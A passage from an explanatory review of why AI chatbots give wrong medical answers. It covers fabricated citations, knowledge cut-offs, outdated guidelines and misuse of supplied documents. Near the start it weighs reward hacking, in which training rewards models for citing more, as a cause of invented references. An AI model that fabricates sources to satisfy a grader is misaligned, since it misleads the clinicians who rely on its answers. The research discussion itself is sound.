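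The overall rise is also hard to interpret, because base models rarely cite anything. The base version of OLMo 2 cited a source in 5% of its answers, and the finished version did so in 76%. Most of the increase in fabrication came in the first stage of training after the base model, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The stages after that, which reward preferred or verifiably correct answers, added much less.

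The prediction about prompts was correct. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, fabrication rose from 34% to 74% of answers in models with later training and fell from 9% to under 1% in base models. When the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, the models with later training fabricated in about 45% of answers, so length accounts for only part of the rise. The difference between these models and base models was about as large in medicine as in the other two fields. Qwen2.5-72B, the only base model among the three added checkpoints, was an exception. It fabricated more when asked for citations, and Naboulsi could not explain why.

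For the internal measure, Naboulsi trained two probes on the activations of one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random fabricated reference as more suspect than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe trained on general true and false statements scored 0.43, while the one trained on citations scored 0.89 when tested on different questions. The activations therefore differ between real and fabricated references, but the difference isn't a general signal of falsehood. The registered prediction concerned a 70-billion-parameter model, which Naboulsi lacked the computing resources to test.

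The last measure was surface plausibility. Naboulsi trained a simple judge to compare answers by features such as the number of citations and whether the authors' names looked plausible, without checking that the works existed. As predicted, it rated the finished model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs, but this fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. Such a grader would reward a model mainly for citing more, and very little for how convincing the citations looked.

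The prompt experiment tests the second explanation most directly, because the model's weights, and hence its knowledge, stayed the same. A gap in knowledge alone can't explain why one added request doubles fabrication. When another prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers that cited anything dropped from 68% to 32% across the 12 checkpoints. The models could evidently withhold citations, though this figure doesn't show whether the citations they withheld would have been wrong.

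Reward hacking is only one possible explanation. A model that has learned to follow instructions will supply two references when asked for two, and some will be false if it doesn't have real ones. More citations also mean more chances for at least one to be fabricated. Naboulsi accepts that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the cause. The absolute rates are also uncertain, because an AI judge classified most of the references. In a sample that Naboulsi checked alone, about a fifth of the judge's "fabricated" verdicts were wrong. The rise was 32% to 57% in an analysis that followed the original plan more strictly.

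### Inability or incentive

An experiment that did change the reward, though not for citations, suggests that both inability and incentive matter. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, asked models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger system. The models were overconfident, and prompting alone did not make their decisions reliable. The team then measured each model's ability by having it try every question five times, and trained it with a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of whether it solved the question.

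They scored the decisions with macro F1, which gives equal weight to how well the model identifies the questions it can and can't solve. A perfect score is 1. Qwen3-4B's score on mathematics rose from 0.51 to 0.85, while its ability to solve the problems stayed about the same. Gains on science questions, which included health, were generally smaller. So a model can become much better at judging which problems it can solve without becoming better at solving them, as we would expect from the incentive view.

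A probe that left the weights of Qwen3-4B unchanged scored 0.71. This suggests that the original model already contained a good deal of information about its limits that it did not use in its decisions. The remaining gain, from 0.71 to 0.85, may reflect something the model learned during training or information that the probe was too simple to extract. Inability and incentive are therefore hard to separate even here. Mathematics problems also differ from references because a problem can look difficult, while an obscure trial may have an ordinary title.

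### Errors that leave no sign of doubt

Inside the model, some errors look like successful recall. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model's false answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama and Chicago appear together in many texts, and this association produces a correct answer when the question is where Obama studied but a false one when the question is where he was born.

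The team put 12,293 factual prompts to Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, and sorted its errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, and otherwise as unassociated. Associated errors made up 16% of the total, but about 29% for the most popular subjects. The model produced them through nearly the same internal process as correct answers, and detectors that read internal states mostly failed to tell the two apart. The team also tried to train the model to decline only the questions it got wrong. It learned to decline 82% of the questions with unassociated errors, but only 33% of those with associated errors.

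In medicine, this is a serious problem for the second explanation. If thousands of texts link drug A to an infection, "drug A" is likely to be an associated error once the guideline changes. The model may then have no signal of ignorance to act on, and training it to abstain could make it withhold many correct answers about well-known drugs.

A model can be certain of a wrong answer even when it is able to give the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that such errors recur across different settings and that existing remedies do little to reduce them. *HACK* (2025) isolates them by confirming that a model consistently answers a direct question correctly, then looking for equivalent prompts that make it fail. These errors aren't simple gaps in knowledge, but the model also doesn't show the doubt that the second explanation requires.

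Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked inside models of up to 14 billion parameters for the right answer itself. In a substantial fraction of failures, they could decode its first token from the middle layers even though the model produced a different one. When they raised that token's support to the level typical of correct answers, most of the models produced it in most failures. Yet most of the full answers were still wrong, so information that researchers can decode may be too incomplete for the model to use. The method also requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it cannot serve as a remedy.

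Naboulsi's citation probe shows only that the signal it detects correlates with fabricated references. The study did not alter the signal to see whether fabrication changed, so the signal could reflect some property of fabricated references that has no influence on whether the model produces them. Ferrando's and Nguyen's interventions provide better evidence of cause, but they concern unfamiliar names and unanswerable questions rather than citations.

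Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, because researchers need access to the weights. Nguyen and colleagues extended their classifier to models of 27 and 35 billion parameters, where it improved decisions by an average of 6.3 percentage points on new question sets. Frontier models may recognise their limits better or represent them differently. In OpenAI's experiment with stated penalties, four frontier models from 2025 abstained more when the prompt gave them a reason to, which suggests that they too have some usable signal of what they don't know.

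### A test that would separate the two explanations

This explanation and the statistical one differ on whether a model that is about to make an error has information that could distinguish the error from a correct answer. Showing that penalties reduce guessing would not settle this, because bad grading could be why a model does not use that information. Changing the reward for citations, as Naboulsi proposes, would help show whether errors come from incentives or from inability, but it would leave the same ambiguity.

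Researchers could test this by controlling which facts appear in a model's training text, as Miao and Kearns did with film records. They would ask about facts the model had seen and facts it had not, keeping the subjects equally familiar so that the model could not separate the two by recognising a name. Then they would strengthen the internal signal of ignorance. If wrong answers fell sharply and nearly all the correct ones remained, the model had the information and failed to act on it. If right and wrong answers fell at the same rate, the signal held no useful information about which facts were missing, as the statistical explanation would predict for arbitrary facts. Nguyen's results are mixed, since amplifying the abstaining components reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other almost as much, while the classifier reduced both. Neither result covers wrong answers to questions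 that have a right one, which this test would need to measure.

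## Explanation three: the model's knowledge has gone out of date

Under the third explanation, a chatbot that still recommends drug A is repeating advice that was correct when people wrote it. If outdated knowledge causes many errors, wrong answers should match formerly correct advice more often than they match other plausible options. Researchers disagree about how much newer training text would help, partly because a model's knowledge does not end neatly at the cut-off date its developer publishes.

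### Why a stated cut-off is approximate

People go on writing about a medical finding for years after it appears, so a model's training data contains little about anything published shortly before its cut-off. Vladika and colleagues measured this in Dolma, the public body of text used to train OLMo 2, a 2024 model. They searched it for the titles of the systematic reviews in their dataset, all from Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in such reviews. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest.

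Recently collected text can also be old. In 2024 Cheng and colleagues tested models on versions of the same documents from different months. They took a model's effective cut-off to be the month whose versions had the lowest perplexity, meaning that the model predicted them best. According to Pęzik and colleagues, these cut-offs often differed from the stated ones because web archives contained a lot of outdated material and developers had failed to remove near-copies of the same page.

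Old advice can outnumber new advice in a model's training data for years after a guideline changes. Suppose 200 new texts a year name the first-line treatment for an infection, and for ten years they all name drug A. The guideline then changes, and every new text names drug B. A model with a cut-off one year later is trained on 2,000 texts naming drug A and 200 naming drug B, so drug B's share is 9%. Two more years of text would raise that share to 23%, and it would reach half ten years after the change. A model that only reproduced these proportions would keep recommending drug A long after its training data included the new guideline. Real texts often carry dates or mention that one drug has replaced another, so a model can do better than this.

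Developers also train models in stages, and later stages may add recent material on some subjects but not others, so a model's knowledge of different subjects can date from different times. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested two small versions of OLMo 2 on 18 recurring facts, wording each question in three ways. Some answers were correct for about 2023, when the training data ended, while others had been correct in earlier years.

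Some developers now publish more than one cut-off date. Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge is reliable up to February 2025 and that its training data ends in July 2025. *FinCutBench* (2026), which tests models on financial knowledge, placed the model's boundary in February. Other developers publish less. *Re-Search* (2026) notes that DeepSeek gives a date for only part of V4-Flash's training data, which it says is from no later than about May 2025, while an outside audit estimated an effective cut-off of July 2025.

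### Measuring the boundary with news questions

LLMLagBench, the test by Pęzik and colleagues, uses questions about events that nobody could have predicted to find where a model's knowledge ends. The team collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions, and kept 1,713 after checking them by hand. One is about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. They rejected questions that a model could answer without having seen the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

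The team prompts each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. A second model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with the correct one. The team then orders the scores by event date and runs an algorithm to detect abrupt drops in the average. The algorithm adds a break only if splitting the series there improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty. It can find several breaks, which matters if a model's knowledge declines in steps. The team also counts refusals separately, since a developer may have trained a model to decline questions about events that its training data covers.

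The results for five models, all released between December 2024 and August 2025, show how far the dates can diverge.

| Model | Developer's date | Date the model gave when asked | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
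| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Grok 4 comes closest to having a clean cut-off. Its score averaged about 1.7 points out of 2 for events up to late 2024, then fell sharply. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points for events before February 2023, 0.93 for the next 22 months and 0.05 after that. Its stated cut-off of January 2025 is therefore accurate as an end point, but its knowledge was already weaker for nearly two years before then. GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge of the news dropped off about nine months before the date OpenAI gives.

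Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the early breaks mark the end of a training stage. This may be right for some models, but 12 of the 35 they list, from nine developers, have their first break in February 2023. The nine developers are unlikely to have all finished a training stage that month. A shared source of web text, or a change in the difficulty of the questions around that time, seems a more likely cause.

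Asking a chatbot for its cut-off is not a reliable substitute for measuring it. Most of the dates in the table are too early, and the one for GPT-OSS-120B is too early by more than two years. Llama 3.3 gave the same date as its developer, but it may have copied that date from its prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that the standard Llama prompt template includes a line giving December 2023 as the cut-off.

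Models also differ in how often they decline questions about later events. After its last break, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash's high rate may not carry over to medicine, because the news questions often contain a date and the prompt invites the model to abstain. A clinician who asks for the first-line treatment gives no date, so nothing in the question shows that the answer may have changed recently.

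### Whether models know what they know in time

Outdated knowledge would be less dangerous if a model's answers showed where that knowledge ends. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,226 date-specific facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026: monthly statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. The models had no access to documents or search.

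The researchers first asked each model to choose the correct value from three or four options. A separate question listed each value twice, once for a model that claimed to know the answer and once for a model that admitted it was guessing. To measure knowledge, the researchers dropped the numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, which left 1,340 facts. Random guessing would get about 27% correct.

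| Model | Correct answers | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it claimed not to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

All four models were more accurate when they claimed to know a fact, so these claims are somewhat informative. But GPT-5 was also right on 61% of the facts it claimed not to know. The gap between its accuracy and its claimed knowledge was widest for share prices, where it picked the right value 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time. The multiple-choice format may explain some of this gap, because recognising the right price among four options is easier than producing it.

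For a clinician, a model that goes on claiming knowledge after its knowledge has run out is more dangerous than one that says "I don't know" when it could have answered, which is mostly an inconvenience. Qian and colleagues dated the end of a model's knowledge to the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its level for 2015 to 2020. They dated the end of its claims in a similar way. For GPT-5, both dates were in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cut-off. After that quarter, GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of practically every fact. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it went on claiming knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters later.

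The gap for Llama barely changed under a looser threshold, while GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six quarters, so the exact figures depend on the method. The test also leaves out the main problem in medicine, which is that correct answers, such as the first-line treatment for an infection, can change in a way that the inflation rate for June 2023 cannot. A model could identify exactly where its training data ends and still have no indication that a particular recommendation has since been replaced.

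### Stale answers and invented ones

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's activations indicate which facts are likely to have changed. The team built 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, using dated records from Wikidata, a public database. The facts cover who led governments, coached teams, chaired organisations and owned companies. A fact counts as changed if the answer at the model's cut-off differs from the answer in April 2026.

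The records help separate outdated answers from invented ones. When the researchers asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it named someone who does not appear in the club's record. The researchers call this second kind of error confabulation, though they note that a gap in the database could also cause a mismatch.

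They trained a probe to detect changed facts in six models with up to 9 billion parameters and cut-offs between September 2022 and June 2024. The results are ranking scores, as for Naboulsi's citation probe, not percentages of correct answers. The probe ranked a random changed fact above a random unchanged one 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Methods based on uncertainty, consistency or correctness averaged between 49% and 56%, which is close to chance. A second probe ranked stale answers against invented ones correctly 89% to 99% of the time. The 89% figure is very uncertain because that model gave only 18 stale answers.

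A model cannot have read about a change that happened after its training ended, so the first probe must be detecting something that makes a change likely. A formula based only on how often the post had changed hands in the past scored 71% on facts with at least one earlier change, so that rate explains part of the result. The probe scored about 90% on the same facts. Its scores also depended on the model. When two models received the same question about a fact that changed between their cut-offs, the probe for the older model almost always gave the higher score.

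This makes looking for signs of doubt a less promising way to catch outdated answers. Almost a third of the outdated answers were less uncertain, by a standard measure of the model's probabilities, than a typical correct answer. The signal of change was also largely separate from the signals of uncertainty and error. It is unknown whether a similar signal exists for medical advice. Coaches and prime ministers change often and regularly, but a medical guideline may stand for two years or fifteen. Elbadry and colleagues leave medical guidelines to future work.

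Their counts are also relevant to the claim that old knowledge explains most errors. When the fact had changed, about 72% of the six models' wrong answers matched nobody in the records, and 28% named a former holder of the post. In small models, then, a change in the facts seems to lead to more invented names than outdated ones. Slightly more than half of the answers that named a former holder named someone who had left before the model's cut-off, so a later cut-off would not necessarily have corrected them.

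### When the medical evidence changes

Vladika and colleagues found changed verdicts for only 512 of their 16,501 questions, but most of the reviews in the dataset have never been updated. Of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, a third had changed verdict. The possible verdicts are that the evidence supports a treatment, refutes it, or is insufficient, and the most common change was from insufficient evidence to a definite answer.

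The team put the 512 questions to eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025 and gave them no documents to consult. It graded the answers twice, once against the latest verdicts and once against the verdicts those had replaced. It scored them with F1, which rises when a model finds more of the cases that belong under each verdict and puts fewer other cases there.

Vladika and colleagues' results do not show a strong preference for old evidence, although their paper concludes that all eight models relied on outdated knowledge. Six models scored higher on the older verdicts, by 0.2 to 4.8 points out of 100. OLMo 2 and Llama 3.3 scored higher on the newer ones, by 2.9 and 7.4 points. The models chose the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers, compared with about 33% expected from choosing at random among three verdicts.

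The full set of questions provides better support. Averaged over five models, scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year. The models' training data ran into 2023, so the cut-off cannot explain a decline that began about six years earlier. Questions from newer reviews may be harder. We would also expect the decline if models learn best what people have written about most, because older reviews are mentioned more often in OLMo's training text.

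### A changed recommendation: probiotics for premature babies

Necrotising enterocolitis is a dangerous bowel disease that mainly affects babies born very early. A 2014 Cochrane review concluded that giving premature babies probiotics prevented severe cases and reduced deaths, and that the evidence strongly supported a change in practice. The 2023 version rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and called for more large, high-quality trials to inform policy and practice.

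Vladika and colleagues asked Mistral 24B, released in January 2025, whether probiotics reduce the risk of the disease in these babies. The model answered that they do and cited a Cochrane review from 2014.

The citation is real and supports the claim, so only a search for a newer version would reveal the problem. The model is too certain, because the 2023 review finds the evidence too weak to settle whether probiotics work. That uncertainty matters to a doctor deciding whether to give live bacteria to a very small baby.

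The answer alone is not enough to establish whether Mistral's training data included the 2023 review. A later cut-off would help if the review appeared too late to be included, but might help only slowly if the data already contained it alongside nine years of articles citing the 2014 version. Asking the model what the 2023 review concluded could help distinguish these cases. An accurate reply would suggest that the model had the newer information but did not use it when the question left out the year.

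A model with outdated knowledge can also recommend something that experts have since stopped recommending. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug. The 2024 European urology guideline recommended considering it for some patients with urothelial cancer. The 2025 edition removed the recommendation after the drug's US approval for that cancer was withdrawn.

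### A gradual decline in place of a sharp drop

If the cut-off date were the main cause of outdated advice, accuracy should hold up until that date and then fall sharply. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) did not find this pattern in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. To build their test, TempoMed-Bench, they matched successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, then used language models to extract 721 changes in advice and turn each into an exam question. Each question offers the current advice, the earlier advice, two other plausible options and "I don't know".

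One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, fatty liver and blood sugar in the diabetic range. Under the 2022 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, she is not obese, because her BMI is below 25. The 2024 guideline also counts waist size and related illness, so under it she has clinical obesity. The question names the guideline and its year.

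GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time, the earlier advice 15% and one of the other two options 3%. The remaining answers were invalid or "I don't know". When it chose a wrong treatment or test, it chose the outdated one in about five cases out of six, as the third explanation predicts. The pattern was weaker in small models, and Gemma 3 4B chose the outdated option in only 55% of such errors. Models may also choose the earlier advice more often because it is real advice, whereas a language model made up the other two wrong options.

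Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the models' cut-offs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer advice appears less often in training text. This would explain the decline before the cut-offs, but not the correct answers about guidelines issued afterwards, which no model could have read. In some of those cases, the model may have learned of the trials that led to the new advice, and in others the wording may have made the answer easy to guess. In one sample question about safety checklists, the correct option is by far the longest and most detailed.

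The team then changed only the year, so that the earlier advice became the right answer. Accuracy dropped to between 25% and 54% of its level on the current guidelines. In one comparison, GPT-5 answered 80% of the current questions correctly and 38% of the historical ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that old text simply outweighs new text, because accuracy should then be higher on the older guidelines.

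More likely, models learn pieces of advice without reliably learning when each applied. Guan and colleagues tested this by asking models whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that had learned the history would reject the new advice before the change and accept it afterwards, and do the reverse for the old advice. GPT-5 did this for 3.6% of the changes tested. In 78% of cases, its answers switched back and forth in no sensible order.

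### Does a later cut-off fix outdated advice?

The best evidence that outdated knowledge causes errors comes from *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, which tested models on 363 multiple-choice questions about the differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's guideline on treating COVID-19. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose cut-offs fall before the newer version, did significantly worse than the other models. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which have later cut-offs, all scored over 90%.

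The study attributes the difference to the cut-off, but the comparison cannot separate the cut-off's effect from other differences between the models. Llama 3.3 70B has more than five times as many parameters as Llama 2 13B, and its developers had improved their training methods in the meantime. A fairer test would continue training a single model on newer text and change nothing else. The similar scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggest that once the training data covers a change, a stronger model does little better, although both scored above 90%, which left little room for improvement.

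COVID-19 is also an especially favourable subject. Few medical topics have ever produced so much writing so quickly, so the amount written about the new advice did not take ten years to catch up with the amount written about the old. Llama 3.3 effectively had several cut-offs, depending on how much people had written about each subject. Its stated cut-off is December 2023, but its knowledge of the news dropped in September 2023, and its knowledge of economic figures had fallen to chance level by the second half of 2021. It still scored over 90% on changes to the COVID-19 guideline up to June 2023.

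The seemingly conflicting findings are therefore fairly consistent. A later cut-off probably corrects outdated advice on common conditions once the new advice is well known. It should help less with a guideline that changed shortly before the cut-off, or with a rare disease that few people write about. The decline before the cut-off in both medical datasets is consistent with this, as are the cases of former coaches and ministers who had left their posts before the models' training ended. It is uncertain how much of the problem remains in the newest models, because the strongest model in these three medical tests was GPT-5, from August 2025.

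Even training data that covered everything up to the cut-off would contain nothing published after it. *FinCutBench* measured a cut-off of March 2026 for Gemini, the date Google gives, so the model was about eight months out of date when the benchmark appeared in November. To use a guideline issued in that gap, the model needs the new text in its context. Even then, it may keep part of the old advice, as *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* found (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026).

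## Explanation four: the model misuses the text it is given

Giving a chatbot the current guideline corrects outdated advice only if the chatbot uses the text properly. According to the fourth explanation, many errors arise at this step. The chatbot may recommend drug A based on what it learned in training, even though its search returned the new guideline. It may also make the opposite error, ignoring its training, which correctly favoured drug B, and recommending drug A because the clinician pasted in an old letter that does so.

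To distinguish these failures from missing knowledge, researchers ask each question at least twice, once without a document (closed-book) and once with one. If the model is right closed-book and wrong with the document, the document probably caused the error. If the document contains the right answer and the model is wrong both times, it failed to use the document. Some answers would change between attempts anyway, so small differences between the two conditions are weak evidence that the document had an effect.

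### Correct, incorrect and conflicting documents

In HealthContradict, Zhang and colleagues applied this method to 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. They collected 920 pairs of real web pages that gave opposite answers, and took the correct answer from scientific evidence. The pages averaged about 2,350 words. Each model answered with no page, with each page alone, and with both pages in both orders.

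| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |

Meditron3-8B is Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, with further training on medical text. A correct page raised its score by 8.7 points, and an incorrect one lowered it by 21.6. The original Llama's score fell by 40 points with an incorrect page and also fell with a correct one. The right answer was "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored higher than every model here that saw only an incorrect page.

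When the pages conflicted, Meditron scored less than 3 points lower than it did without any pages, while Llama scored 18 to 24 points lower. GPT-4o gained 17 points if the correct page came first but less than 4 if it came second. Search engines don't rank pages by whether they are true, so an order effect this large could change the answer a clinician reads.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models fail more often by relying too much on memory than by following a misleading page, but the two rates they compare have different denominators. Given a correct page, Meditron stayed wrong on 38.3% of the questions it had got wrong closed-book. An incorrect page misled it on 31.9% of the questions it had got right, a much larger group. As a share of all 920 cases, about 7% stayed wrong despite a correct page, while an incorrect page turned about a quarter from right to wrong. When models already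 know most of the answers, an incorrect page can therefore introduce more errors than a correct one can fix.

The prompt also told the models to answer from the document they were given, so a model that followed an incorrect page was doing as instructed. That instruction does less to justify the model's confidence. When asked whether mobile phones cause cancer, Llama correctly answered "no" with a probability of 0.72 when it had no page, but answered "yes" with a probability of 0.87 when given an incorrect one. Meditron kept the correct answer, but its probability fell from 0.74 to 0.59, as it should when a model is given evidence against its answer.

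### What decides between memory and context

*Memory vs. Context?* studies the same conflict with much simpler prompts. A typical one states that London is the capital of Poland and then asks for Poland's capital. Across 31 models, larger ones tended to give the remembered answer more often. In 17 of the models, the remembered answer was also more common for countries that texts mention frequently. If this holds in medicine, models will be least likely to use new text about common conditions, for which the training data contains the most old advice.

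Both tendencies have large exceptions. Later training reduced Qwen3 models' reliance on memory by about 13 percentage points on average, but increased it by about 21 in one version of Ministral-3. The phrasing of the prompt mattered even more. Replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course" caused a 95-point change in how often Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital. A result from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of whether a model generally relies on the text it is given.

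The conflict may also depend on the task. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open models turn lists of claims about Czech and Slovak subjects, some true and some deliberately false, into sentences. The researchers expected the models to reproduce the false claims less faithfully, but the difference was only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5.

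That figure comes from using Kimi K3, another language model, as the judge. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same sentences, the difference was 0.18, three to four times as large. A study that used only DeepSeek would have reported a clear context–memory conflict. But Kimi is the more credible judge, because on sentences set aside for checking, its agreement with human raters was 0.71, against 0.35 for DeepSeek, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Even Kimi was more lenient than the human raters on true facts, by more than the 0.05 difference found when it was the judge, so the real effect could be zero.

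In some individual cases, a model did use a fact from memory instead of the one it was given. The data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout changed this to 1620, the true year, despite instructions to preserve every value. A model that summarised a patient's record in this way might replace an unusual dose with the usual one.

### Revised guidelines

The case that matters most for outdated advice is a new guideline that contradicts the old one. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested this case under three conditions, using 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. The full-evidence condition gave a model the earlier recommendation and text from the updated guideline. The second condition gave it only the earlier recommendation, and the third, closed-book, gave it neither.

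GPT-5 graded each full-evidence answer on whether it reflected the change at all, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it fully adopted the change. In the clinician's case, an answer that recommended drug B but left out the lower dose for patients with failing kidneys would reflect the change without fully adopting it.

| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Fully adopted it |
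|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

These are four of the 14 models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model and the best of the group, still fell short of full adoption in 22% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B, the worst, in 49%. Qwen3-4B did particularly badly when one recommendation replaced another, reflecting 94.5% of these changes but fully adopting only 41.1%.

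The choice of judge seems to matter less here than it did for Kochelka and colleagues. Two clinicians assessed 300 of the answers and found full adoption in 52.0% of them, while GPT-5 found it in 57.3%. The clinicians considered 61 of the other 144 answers to be clinically incorrect, so incomplete adoption was often harmless.

Qwen3-4B did not fully adopt the updated evidence in 41.5% of its answers. Common problems included omitted details, missing conditions and the wrong strength of recommendation. Only 5.9% of answers retained outdated content, so the results give little support for old knowledge as the cause of these failures. When the prompt told the model to give priority to the updated evidence, outdated content fell to 4.3% of answers, but full adoption barely changed.

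Even the outdated content may have come from the full-evidence prompt, which included the earlier recommendation, rather than from the model's weights. A fourth condition, with only the new guideline in the prompt, would show how much old advice the model supplies from its weights. Without that condition, the study is better evidence that models use correct text incompletely than that they reject it.

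### Details that do not exist

A chatbot can also accept something false that it could easily have questioned. In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples from the 300 queries, a lab test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Six chatbots accepted the inventions in 50% to 82% of cases. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites only the 82% figure, which was the worst chatbot's result.

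The team then added a one-line warning to the prompt that the information might be inaccurate. This cut the errors nearly in half, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*.

A newer model did no better by default. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, reran the test on GPT-5. It adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a cautionary prompt, its rate fell to 7.67%, so GPT-5 could usually avoid the error but usually did not without the prompt. This resembles the second explanation, in which a model fails to act on a signal it already has.

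The same cautious prompt might also make a model question a genuine but rare medical test. The low rate does not rule this out, because every case in the experiment contained an invented detail and a model that doubted everything would have got a perfect score. Measuring this side effect would require cases with nothing false in them.

It is uncertain how often such inventions occur in practice. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of tests of this kind, classes Omar's original study as unlike real use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. A doctor who makes a mistake in a real note is more likely to write down the wrong real test than a nonexistent one.

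Tests published in 2026 have found the same weakness in other settings. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models. They found clinically consequential errors in 26.7% of answers to questions with an invented element and 1.8% of answers to the others. In a more realistic test, described in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, researchers added a single false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that most kinds of faulty argument made the tested models less likely to accept a false claim, but an appeal to authority made them more likely to accept it.

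### One false sentence in a medical question

A model has learned nothing about an invented term that could conflict with the text it is given. The conflict is sharper when the text contradicts an answer the model would otherwise get right. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a false sentence in support of one wrong option to multiple-choice medical questions. Across 11 model configurations, most from 2026, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models changed 51.5% of their correct answers to wrong ones, usually to the option that the false sentence supported.

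Medical knowledge did little to protect the models from false claims in the text they were given. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, had the highest score on the original questions, at 83.5%, but abandoned 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4 scored nearly as high, at 81.3%, and abandoned 36.1%. False claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, misled the models 69.5% of the time.

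The models did much better when the prompt included a true statement for the right option alongside false ones for all the others. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text. Even so, 18.7% of the answers that had been right became wrong, while improvements in other answers kept the average up. The strongest commercial models lost fewer than 10% of their correct answers. They can therefore weigh competing claims fairly well, and are most vulnerable when the prompt contains only a false claim.

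Clinical reviewers judged a sample of the questions and found that the original answer remained correct in 84.3% of cases after the false sentence was added. In the rest, a model may have had good reason to change its answer. The test also always gives the model a false claim, so it cannot measure what share of ordinary errors comes from misleading context.

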